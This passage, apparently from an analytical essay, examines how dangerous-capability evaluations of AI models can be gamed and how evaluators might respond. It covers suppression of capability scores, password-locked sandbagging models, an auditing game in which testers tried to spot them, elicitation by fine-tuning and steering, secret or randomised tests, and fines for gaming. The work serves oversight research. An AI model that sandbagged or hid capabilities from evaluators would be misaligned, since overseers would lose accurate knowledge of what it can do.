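The absence of cases is only weak evidence that developers don't do this. Anyone could compare Meta's leaderboard entry with the model it released, but developers run many dangerous-capability tests themselves, on versions of a model that outsiders never see. On the other hand, strict safeguards for models that score highly are fairly recent, so developers have had less time and less reason to game these tests than to raise their leaderboard rankings.

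Anthropic announced the closest known case in *Claude Opus 4.7*, its April 2026 release announcement for the model. The company said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It was using Opus 4.7 to test new cyber safeguards before any broad release of models as capable as Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time.

Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but both scored 96% on one hacking benchmark. On another, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, the rate of partial success rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7. Full success stayed near 1%, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview.

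This was not gaming as the model defines it, because Anthropic disclosed the effort and, as Mowshowitz notes, had not yet added cybersecurity to its formal list of risk dimensions, so there was no official cyber cut-off to pass. The scores don't show whether the training removed some capability, suppressed it or had little effect. To find out, someone would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort, or try to train the missing skill back in.

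## When the evaluator also trains the model

An evaluator can also train models, contrary to the fifth premise that it only measures them. In tune-before-test, a protocol researchers have proposed for ordinary leaderboards, the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues analysed this protocol as a game between developers who all want high scores.

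### A leaderboard that never settles

Each developer in this game has a model with a general capability θ, which the developers know and the leaderboard's designer does not. A developer can put effort e into training for this particular benchmark, at a cost c(e), and its model then scores v(θ, e). The developer in rank j receives a reward R(j), such as users or publicity, and a better rank never brings a smaller reward. Its payoff is

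R(rank) − c(e).

Suppose first place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million. Developer A has the better model, but Developer B can overtake it by spending $1 million on training if A spends nothing.

1. If neither developer trains, B can spend $1 million to gain $6 million, so it does.
2. A then does a little training of its own to take back first place.
3. B is second again and has wasted its money, so it would rather not have trained.
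4. If B doesn't train, A has no need to either, and both are back where they started.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by departing alone, and this game has none. (The developers here choose definite amounts of training. Chen and colleagues don't consider developers who randomise.)

The general result follows from the fact that in any equilibrium, a weaker model cannot outrank a stronger one. The weakest model therefore comes last whatever its developer spends, so its developer spends nothing. The developer of the next weakest can then stay ahead for free, so it spends nothing either, and the same reasoning continues up to first place. The only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. It exists if, for every rank r below the first,

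c(eᵣ) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r),

where eᵣ is the effort that the model in rank r needs to overtake the one just above it. If even one developer can overtake for less than the move is worth, there is no equilibrium. This is most likely when models score close together, or when the reward jumps sharply between two ranks.

In tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every model an amount Δ of training, so the scores become v(θ, e + Δ). Chen and colleagues assume that each further bit of training adds less to a score than the last. They also assume that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. Tuning raises the stronger model's score, so the weaker model typically needs more training to match it. Once the training needed to overtake costs at least as much as overtaking is worth at every rank, the equilibrium returns, with nobody training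 for the benchmark and the ranking following capability.

### Eighteen steps or 384,668

To check their assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for capability and trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step. According to curves fitted to the results, 18 extra steps are enough to change the ranking if the evaluator does no tuning, but 384,668 would be needed if the evaluator tunes for 3,000 steps.

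The figure of 384,668 steps is extrapolated to about 128 times the longest run in the study, and where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in its height can change the estimate by many thousands of steps. The direction of the effect has better support than its size. The assumptions largely held on eight other benchmarks, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, further training could not make a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so there would have been no reason to try. Chen and colleagues expect real competitors to be closer in capability than these five models were.

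Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up one place were worth 1,000 steps of training, only about 4 steps of tuning would deter the developer with the most to gain from overtaking.

### What a cut-off needs instead

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to dangerous capabilities, because in Chen and colleagues' model more training never lowers a score. That fits a leaderboard, where the developer's training and the evaluator's both raise the score. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer's training lowers the score and the evaluator's raises it again.

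Under a pass/fail rule, developers also don't compete with each other for rank. Each developer compares its model with a fixed number, so its best choice doesn't depend on what other companies do. This makes it easy for developers to settle on a choice, but they may settle on suppression.

For a cut-off to work, a model's score after the evaluator's training must not depend on earlier suppression. If a model scores 70 after that training whether or not its developer first suppressed its score to 40, the developer has wasted the money it spent on suppression, and the evaluator can move the cut-off back to the danger level.

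This also changes which kind of training is profitable. In the earlier example, suppression cost $2 million per point and removal $3 million, so a developer facing a single score always chose suppression. With a tuned score, only removal helps. The developer of a model at 66 would spend a little over $18 million to remove just over six points, gain $30 million by passing, and release a model that is actually safer.

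The evaluator's training has to undo the suppression, not just raise scores. If it added 20 points to every model's score, it would only shift the scale, and the developer would gain as much from suppression as before.

The evaluator's training is useful even if it doesn't restore all the lost points. If it recovers 90% of whatever the developer suppressed, the developer has to suppress ten points to lower the tuned score by one, which costs $20 million instead of $2 million. The shift drops from 15 points to 1.5, and the cut-off can rise from 45 to 58.5.

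Tuning the model before scoring it helps even when suppression has a one-off cost, the case in which lowering the cut-off failed completely. The developer can then push any score down to 0 at no extra cost, but the score after tuning will still be at least 90% of the original. A model that started at 70, for example, will score at least 63. With a cut-off of 54, only models that started below 60 can pass, but honest developers with safe models between 54 and 60 will fail unless they suppress too.

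### The auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how much an evaluator gains from being able to train the model. One team prepared five models, three of them benign and two that underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to work out which models underperformed.

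In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. Its members read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly. They gave every benign model more than a 90% chance of sandbagging, and concluded that the only model anyone should deploy was one of the two that really were sandbagging. (To win, they had to give high probabilities to the sandbaggers, so they may have exaggerated their confidence.)

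In the second phase, the evaluators had another 80 hours and could train the models. For each test, they repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single record of Claude, a stronger model, solving one problem correctly, and kept the version that scored highest. This exposed the sandbagger they had wanted to deploy, and they ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying the method on a set of hacking exercises, the only test on which the other sandbagger underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, that model's score on the exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

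Two out of five is a poor result, but the team had a harder job than an evaluator with a cut-off. They had to distinguish a score that someone had held down from one that was simply lower than it could have been. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is relative to the model's real capability, which the tester may not know. An evaluator with a cut-off needs only a score that suppression can't lower, and doesn't have to judge anyone's honesty. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone can detect it.

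The training also raised scores that nobody had suppressed. One benign model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and an unmodified reference model gained as much on part of a reasoning test. In the hacking exercises, training raised the sandbagger's score by 35 points, far more than the 13 points it gained from its password. The most extreme case was tic-tac-toe, where most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

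The demonstration also had to come from the right test. Training on other tests restored much of the performance of the model that underperformed on many tasks, but had almost no effect on the one that underperformed only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped neither. An evaluator therefore needs a correct solution for each kind of task, and open-ended work such as research may have no agreed solution. For such cases, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, in which the evaluator rewards the model's good attempts, provided someone can judge the attempts reliably.

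The small experiment used ten models across a trial game and a final game, with a single team of testers. Both sandbaggers in the final game started from the same Llama model. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than models that resist elicitation. The result shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a frontier model.

### Earlier and later experiments

Earlier studies had similar results. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning reliably brought out the hidden capability of password-locked models. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden capability of such models, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, could not.

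*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports much better results from a different kind of steering. The method records a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it holds back, and finds the direction in which the two differ. It then sets the activity along that direction to its value during honest answers, whereas earlier methods only nudged it. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between hidden and visible performance. Fine-tuning did about as well. Adding random noise to the models, another proposed method, failed on all eleven.

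This could avoid the worst side effect of training. The adjustment contains no information about individual questions and doesn't change the model's weights, so it should restore a hidden capability without teaching a new one. But it needs examples of the model answering honestly. In the main experiments, these came from supplying the password, which a developer hiding a capability would not hand over. Le and colleagues say a few honest examples from elsewhere could serve instead.

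They also found that each way of making a model sandbag had its own direction. An adjustment fitted to models told to underperform did not work on models trained to underperform. The method failed altogether on one kind of locked model. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

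### When training teaches the model

Suppose the danger level and the cut-off are both 60. One developer has suppressed a dangerous model's score from 70 to 40. Another developer has a model that scores 50 without suppression and is safe, because an attacker could train it only as far as 54. The table shows what each model might score after different amounts of training by the evaluator.

| Evaluator's training | Dangerous model, suppressed from 70 to 40 | Safe model at 50 |
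|---|---|---|
| None | 40, a false pass | 50, passes |
| Less than an attacker could do | 55, a false pass | 51, passes |
| As much as an attacker could do | 70, fails | 54, passes |
| Much more than an attacker could do | 70, fails | 62, a false alarm |

The suppressed model returns to 70 and the evaluator catches it, but the heaviest training also raises the safe model's score to 62, so it fails too. If someone who stole the safe model could also train it to 62, then 62 is its restorable score and the evaluator was right to fail it. The result is a false alarm if the evaluator used money, data or expertise that no attacker would have, or if the model learned the test rather than the skill, as with the tic-tac-toe moves.

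An evaluator that prefers heavy training could raise the cut-off instead. A model exactly at the danger level would score between 62 and 70 after this training. If it would score 66, a cut-off of 66 classifies both models correctly. As on a leaderboard, training can raise scores without causing a problem if it keeps them in the right order.

This has two drawbacks. The evaluator would have to know what a model at the danger level scores after the training, and it may never have had such a model to test. The training also narrows the gap between the two models' scores from 20 points to 8. If the test can be wrong by 5 points either way, the safe model might score 67 and the dangerous one 65. The same test would have easily distinguished an unsuppressed model at 70 from one at 50.

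Keeping the version with the highest score, as the auditing team did, makes false alarms even more likely. Scores vary by chance from one version to the next, so the highest score will tend to overstate what a model can do. The evaluator could reduce this overstatement by using one set of questions to choose the version and another to score it.

### How much training an attacker could do

OpenAI made the largest public attempt to match an attacker before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend perhaps several million dollars on computing, but could not train such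 a model from scratch.

A model's score can mean little if the evaluator hasn't fine-tuned the model first, as one biology test shows. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored 0 on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance cut refusals almost to zero. After further training on biology and web browsing, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

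Other scores moved less. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had made a dataset specifically to teach this skill. In cybersecurity, where the original model had not refused anything, training raised scores on professional-level exercises by no more than the margin of error. Three other methods added no more than four points each. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released the weights. Heavy training therefore doesn't always push a model past the cut-off, at least when the model has already had a lot of general training.

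The estimate could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that they did not add back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. But some of their data took more expertise to assemble than a novice attacker would have. An evaluator with the same computing budget as an attacker may therefore still have less data and more expertise than the attacker.

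METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including one to spell out the attacker's computing power, expertise and access to data. The review did not cover actors with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that version, so the attacker's own budget would be a poor guide to the model's restorable score.

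METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the trained model's score but not how close it came to the cut-off. OpenAI both developed and evaluated the model. A developer that wanted to pass could put less effort into training, and the resulting score would look like evidence that the model could not do better.

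### The duty in the EU Code

The European Commission's Code of Practice covers this kind of training in Appendix 3.2. Companies that sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The Code lists fine-tuning as a suitable method, along with prompting, tools and extra computing time. At a minimum, companies must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk in question.

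This comes close to the third row of the table, where the evaluator trains the model as much as an attacker could. The requirement depends on which attackers the company considers. A company that considers only attackers who send prompts could meet this minimum without finding out whether further training would restore a dangerous capability.

The appendix sets a minimum for elicitation but no maximum, so a company may train a model well beyond what attackers could do. The Code also gives no figures for computing power or data. That is understandable when attackers differ so much between biology and cybersecurity, but two companies could test equally dangerous models with very different amounts of training and both say they had complied.

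Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, suitable access to its internals, and enough time and computing power. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The team in the auditing game had 80 person-hours for its training phase, about ten working days for one person, and missed a sandbagging model that one more round of training would probably have exposed.

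Signing the Code is optional, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. Access to models matters most here, because a regulator with only the developer's report can't tell whether a model had no hidden capability to restore or nobody tried hard to train it.

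## Secret and random tests

The first premise is that the evaluator announces its test and cut-off in advance and changes neither. The evaluator could instead keep the questions, the kinds of task or the cut-off secret. Secrecy requires an outside evaluator, because a company that writes and runs its own test knows all three.

### What an evaluator can hide

Hiding the questions stops a developer from training its model on the answers, but it does much less to prevent suppression. In the password experiments, suppression carried over to new questions, so a developer can suppress a capability without knowing what the evaluator will ask.

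Hiding the cut-off does little to make a test more accurate. Suppose again that the danger level is 60, passing is worth $30 million and each point of reduction costs $2 million. The evaluator says only that the cut-off lies somewhere between 45 and 60. A developer that wants to be sure of passing has to get below 45, so it games the same models it would have gamed under a public cut-off of 45. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* proves more generally that if people prepare for the worst case, hiding only the cut-off has the same effect as changing the cost of gaming and can't raise the best accuracy a designer could reach.

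A secret cut-off can help honest developers. If the real cut-off is 60, a safe model that scores 50 passes without any gaming, whereas a public cut-off of 45 would fail it. But a developer that guesses the real cut-off can lower a model's score from 74 to just under 60 for a little over $28 million, and pass. Results also reveal information about the cut-off. If a model that scores 55 passes, anyone who hears about it knows that the cut-off is above 55. And if suppression has a one-off cost, the developer can aim below the whole range of possible cut-offs for the same price.

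Hiding which kinds of task will be tested is more promising. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* gives the example of a firm that will test job applicants on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Applicants have to prepare for both, which is hardest for those who are weak at one of them. In the paper's simulation, accuracy rose from 88.4% under the standard public rule to 94.5% when applicants faced two possible rules and 99.2% when they faced three. In experiments on employment data, however, a moderate amount of uncertainty usually worked best.

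### The case for a public rule

Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions based on them. They note that regulators sometimes require transparency, but accept that some problems may need secrecy.

Keeping the cut-off secret can hurt the evaluator even if it never leaks. A stricter cut-off works because the evaluator can predict how developers will respond to it. Suppose last year's cut-off was 50 and the evaluator secretly lowers it to 45. Developers still aim just below 50, so every safe model that started between 45 and 60 fails. All of them would have passed if the evaluator had announced the new cut-off.

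Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity". They give a condition under which this price is positive, and recommend publishing the rule when that condition holds. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some cases this multiplies the designer's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. These results concern worst cases and designers who don't randomise, so they don't show that secrecy usually does this much damage.

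Ahmadi and colleagues explain that a designer has more control over how people respond to its rule if it is open about the rule, including any random choices in it, because the designer and the people it judges partly want the same thing. This applies less to a developer that is hiding a dangerous capability.

### Passing models by lottery

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, also expect secrets to leak, so they study rules that are public but random. In one of their examples, half the applicants are qualified, and pretending to be qualified costs an unqualified applicant half of what acceptance is worth. Every fixed rule is right only 50% of the time, because the unqualified can copy whoever it accepts. A better rule accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Pretending now raises an applicant's chance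 of acceptance by only 50 percentage points. That gain is worth no more than pretending costs, so nobody pretends, and the rule is right 75% of the time.

On a capability test, this rule would pass half of the models that looked dangerous. The evaluator can get the same accuracy by reversing the lottery, failing every model that looks dangerous and half of those that look safe. Suppose suppression has a one-off cost of $15 million and passing is worth $30 million. Suppression then gives a developer only an even chance of passing, which is worth $15 million on average, no more than it costs. No developer has a reason to pay for it, so no dangerous model passes.

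Unlike lowering the cut-off, this method can work when suppression has a one-off cost. But the cheaper suppression is, the more safe models the evaluator has to fail by lottery. If suppression cost $1 million, the evaluator would have to fail 29 out of every 30 models that looked safe.

The evaluator would also find it hard to keep the lottery going. Once no developer games the test, the evaluator knows that every model that looks safe is safe, and failing half of them seems pointless. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions, whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the designer can do better still by abandoning it after people have responded. They add that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes.

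Their remedy is to make the measurement itself noisy, so the designer never has the information it would otherwise have to ignore. In the same example, if unqualified applicants look qualified half the time by chance, a fixed rule also reaches 75%. A short capability test is noisy too, but the noise lets some dangerous models pass by luck. The noise also deters gaming only if developers get one attempt, because a developer that can resubmit its model can keep trying until it gets a lucky score.

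### A private set of tasks

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives the most detailed analysis of hidden tasks in AI evaluation. In its model, the developer wants high scores, as on a leaderboard. The evaluator wants models that do well on everything people need, but knows only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer may know others.

Write f(θ) for the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) for the task's social weight, such as the chance that a user will need it. A model's value to society is its average score under those weights. The game has three steps:

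1. The evaluator publishes its method of choosing tasks and the reward for each result.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and reports the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks and has no reason to care about others. Truong and colleagues prove that every fixed set has this weakness unless it covers every relevant task. Their proof adds one task from outside the set, on which some other model does so much better that society would have preferred that model. A fixed public set can therefore fail, but a well-chosen one may still work well in practice.

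Their alternative is the single-sample mechanism. The evaluator draws one task at random from a private set, and the score on that task is the developer's reward. The developer doesn't know what is in the set, so it chooses the model with the best average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up. If p(f) is the weight its beliefs give to task f, society's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

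4B × TV(μ, p).

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task, so it is at most 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights.

A short argument shows where the bound comes from:

1. For each task, take the score of the socially best model minus the score of the developer's model. This difference lies between −B and B.
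2. The developer chose the best model by its own beliefs, so the average difference under p is zero or less.
3. Society's loss is the average difference under μ. Going from p to μ moves a share TV of the weight from some tasks to others, and this can raise the average by at most 2B × TV.

The argument gives 2B, so the published bound of 4B is correct but twice as large as it needs to be.

Suppose four kinds of biology task each have a weight of 25%, but the developer assigns them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.2. If B is 1, the published bound on the loss is 0.8 and the tighter one is 0.4. Since no loss can exceed B, the published bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.25.

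The mechanism also relies on the developer being unsure which tasks the evaluator knows about. A developer will prepare for a task the evaluator has never heard of only if it thinks the evaluator might know about it.

Truong and colleagues tested the theory on data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills to the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions. From this they built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of them, which involved four of the skills. A simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight.

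When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected four of the eight skills, no matter how many tasks were published. When the evaluator drew tasks secretly, a developer that knew about all eight skills came close to the social optimum, provided it had enough sample tasks of its own to learn from. The fewer skills it knew about, the less secrecy helped. The experiment used real questions and answers, but a formula stood in for the developer and no language model was trained, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

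### Leakage and noise

Each round of testing tells the developer more about what the evaluator likes to ask. Truong and colleagues analyse a developer that starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter and updates them with every task it sees. If there are N tasks altogether, its initial beliefs count for as much as N observations. After it has seen m tasks, those observations have a weight of m/(m + N) in its beliefs, and the bound on society's loss is

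4B × m/(m + N).

With 1,000 tasks and ten rounds, an evaluator that uses 10 tasks a round reveals 100 in total, and the bound is 100/1,100, or 9%, of its maximum of 4B. If the evaluator uses 50 tasks a round, it reveals 500, and the bound rises to 500/1,500, or 33%, of the maximum. The published bound then guarantees nothing, because it is about 1.3B, which is more than B.

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. If a model solves half of a set of yes/no tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical error due to chance) is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

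| Tasks per round | Standard error of one score | Bound after ten rounds, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 80% |

(The standard errors assume a large pool of tasks. Drawing 400 from a pool of only 1,000 would reduce the last one to about 0.019.)

Noise matters most near a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60% and a dangerous model would solve 65% of all possible tasks. On a random sample of 25 tasks, it has about a 23% chance of scoring below the cut-off by luck. With 400 tasks, the chance is under 2%. But after ten rounds of that size, the developer has a good idea of what the evaluator asks.

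An evaluator can escape part of this trade-off by changing its tasks. Truong and colleagues let it find gaps in its coverage and correct a fraction ρ of its task mix each round, which makes the developer's old observations go out of date. They then derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks per round,

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. With 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the mix corrected each round and σ equal to 0.5, the formula recommends about five tasks. A score from five tasks has a standard error of about 0.22, which is far too much for a decision worth $30 million. The formula weighs the variance of the score equally against society's loss, and an evaluator with a cut-off would have to give the variance much more weight.

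Replacing tasks is also slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. In their simulations, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could slow the leak of information about its test by keeping the tasks secret and reporting only whether a model passed. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read every question as it arrives.

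### When the developer wants a low score

A developer that wants to pass a dangerous-capability test will choose the model with the lowest average score over the tasks it expects. If it doesn't know which virology tasks the evaluator will use, it has to lower its model's scores across the whole field. This may make removing the capability more attractive than suppressing it, or it may only lead the developer to suppress it more broadly.

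Suppose there are ten kinds of virology task and the evaluator will test one of them. Suppressing the model's score on one kind costs $4 million, and removing the knowledge behind all ten costs $20 million. Passing is still worth $30 million. If the evaluator announces which kind it will test, the developer suppresses the score on that kind for $4 million. If the evaluator chooses secretly and at random, each kind the developer suppresses adds a one-in-ten chance of passing, which is worth $3 million but costs $4 million. The developer then does better to remove the knowledge, which leaves it $10 million ahead.

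If a single $4 million round of training suppresses all ten kinds at once, the developer will use it whether or not the evaluator keeps its choice secret.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that the best random rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule. It is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rule makes some errors and there are two equally good fixed rules that no single response can game together. The password experiments suggest that one response can game multiple tests of the same subject, so the second condition may not hold for such tests.

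Whether lower scores across the field make a model safer depends on the fourth premise, that danger depends on the original model. The opposite is true in Truong and colleagues' game, where a score is the model's real performance, so training that changes the score also changes what society cares about. This describes removal fairly well, but not suppression, which could lower the score on every virology task without changing the restorable score. Secrecy is therefore more useful to an evaluator that also fine-tunes the model on held-back tasks.

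### Test order and predictable bank tests

*Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026), a study of test order, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, a candidate must pass two tests and can change its attributes before each one, at a cost. The tester wants to pass as many qualified candidates as possible without passing any unqualified ones.

If the changes are only for show, the best procedure uses a fixed, public order and tests that are stricter than the real requirements. A random order would make gaming harder, but it would also make passing harder for qualified candidates, and the stricter tests cost fewer of them their place. If the changes are real improvements, a random and undisclosed order is ideal, with tests no stricter than the requirements. Candidates then find it best to meet both requirements at once. (This needs the two requirements to be different enough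 from each other.)

An evaluator that expects suppression would therefore do better with a public order and a stricter cut-off, and one that expects removal would do better with secrecy. AI evaluators can avoid the problem of order by requiring that every test use the same frozen copy of the model, but banks can't freeze their balance sheets. Qiu and Shan describe how European banks report their liquidity monthly but their leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, only quarterly. Some banks have reduced their liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to improve the leverage ratio, then built them up again afterwards. The European Central Bank responded by raising the leverage requirement for six banks, which is equivalent to a stricter cut-off.

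American bank regulators have argued for years about whether to keep their stress-test models secret. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps determine how much capital they must hold. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, who warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks that knew the models could take risks the models measured badly, and so pass without becoming safer.

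His concern has a precedent. The law required the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, to disclose its whole stress-test model. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the regulator's tests never exposed the companies' huge shortage of capital before the financial crisis. The blog treats this as a case of gaming, but it also cites researchers who suggest the disclosure rule may have discouraged the regulator from updating its model. If so, this was an example of the combination Truong and colleagues found worst, a fully public test that rarely changes.

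Even so, the Federal Reserve has become more open. Business groups sued over its secret models (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*), and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models and on the recession scenarios for the 2026 test. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported in February that the final scenarios were substantially the same as the proposed ones, so banks had seen most of the test more than three months before it became final. The Federal Reserve also voted to leave banks' stress capital requirements unchanged until 2027, so for now banks have less to gain from gaming the test.

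Secrecy can also hurt the banks' customers. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that banks facing a secret model may invest too little in socially useful assets for fear of failing. An AI developer facing a secret virology test might similarly remove ordinary biology from its model to avoid failing, which would deprive researchers of a useful tool. Leitner and Williams find that a regulator can correct the underinvestment by making the test easier, although disclosing part of its model may be better, for instance when capital shortfalls do little harm. An evaluator worried about pandemics can't assume that a false pass does little harm, and an easier test would let through more models that are dangerous.

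## Audits and penalties

Under the sixth premise, the only downside of gaming is the effort it takes, so a developer loses nothing if it is caught secretly suppressing a dangerous capability. A government could change this by auditing the models that pass and fining any developer that suppressed such a capability. Unlike a stricter cut-off, which burdens every developer near it, a fine can fall only on developers that gamed the evaluation, if the auditor can identify them.

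### What a fine does to the shift

Suppose an auditor detects suppression with probability q, and the developer then pays a penalty of P million dollars.

1. Lowering a score from x to the cut-off s costs k(x − s), as before.
2. A developer that does this also expects to pay qP on average.
3. It goes ahead if k(x − s) + qP is less than G. Rearranged, that is x < s + (G − qP)/k.

The shift is therefore (G − qP)/k instead of G/k, and it falls to zero once qP reaches G. The table uses the earlier figures (a gain of $30 million from passing, a cost of $2 million per point and a danger level of 60) and adds a penalty of $100 million.

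| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Shift | Right cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 15 points | 45 |
| 10% | $10 million | 10 points | 50 |
| 20% | $20 million | 5 points | 55 |
| 30% | $30 million | 0 | 60 |

The table overstates the benefit of a weak penalty. With detection at 10%, the developer of a safe model at 55 spends $10 million to get below 50 and expects to pay another $10 million in fines. With no penalty, it would have spent the same total, $20 million, to get below 45, so it is no better off. Only the developers of models between 45 and 50 gain. With detection at 30%, the cut-off is back at the danger level and every safe model passes as it is.

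Penalties also work where a lower cut-off fails completely. If a $20 million method can give a model any score, a 10% chance of detection is enough to create an expected penalty of $10 million. That cancels the gain from passing that is left after paying for the method, so no developer buys it, however high its model would score without it.

A fine for suppression can also make removal the better choice. In the earlier example, removal cost $3 million per point and suppression cost $2 million. With an expected fine of $10 million, removal is cheaper for any reduction of less than 10 points, and neither method is worth the cost for a larger one. A 10% detection rate would then end suppression even with the cut-off at 60. This works only if the auditor can distinguish removal from suppression, because a developer that fears a fine for any drop in the score will leave the capability in the model.

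The calculations so far assume that the developer keeps its pass after paying the fine. If it loses the pass too, its expected gain at a 10% detection rate is 0.9 × $30 million minus $10 million, or $17 million, and the shift is 8.5 points. Suppression then stops being profitable at a detection rate of about 23% instead of 30%. However, a fine can't take more than a company has, so a start-up with $50 million can lose only $50 million, even if the law sets a higher fine.

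### Fining the wrong developer

If an audit wrongly penalises 20% of the honest developers that pass, the expected penalty reduces each one's $30 million gain by $20 million. Some may decide that submitting a safe model isn't worth the effort.

Changing the size of the fine doesn't solve this. Suppose an audit has a chance r of wrongly penalising an honest developer. The smallest fine that deters all suppression is G/q, so an honest developer expects to lose rG/q, which is a share r/q of its gain, whatever the gain. With r at 20% and q at 30%, that share is two-thirds. If a government wants honest developers to keep at least 90% of their gain, the audit must be at least ten times as likely to penalise a gamer as an honest developer. If it is equally likely to penalise either, no fine can deter the gamers without taking away the honest developers' entire expected gain.

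Honest companies may also make up most of those penalised. Suppose 100 developers each have a model that passes, and ten of them suppressed their model's capabilities. The same audit would catch three of those ten and wrongly accuse 18 of the other 90, so 18 of the 21 accused developers would be honest.

Current methods of detecting suppression from a model's behaviour are far too unreliable for a court to impose a $100 million fine based on their results. In the auditing game, the team that could not train the models classified only one of the five correctly.

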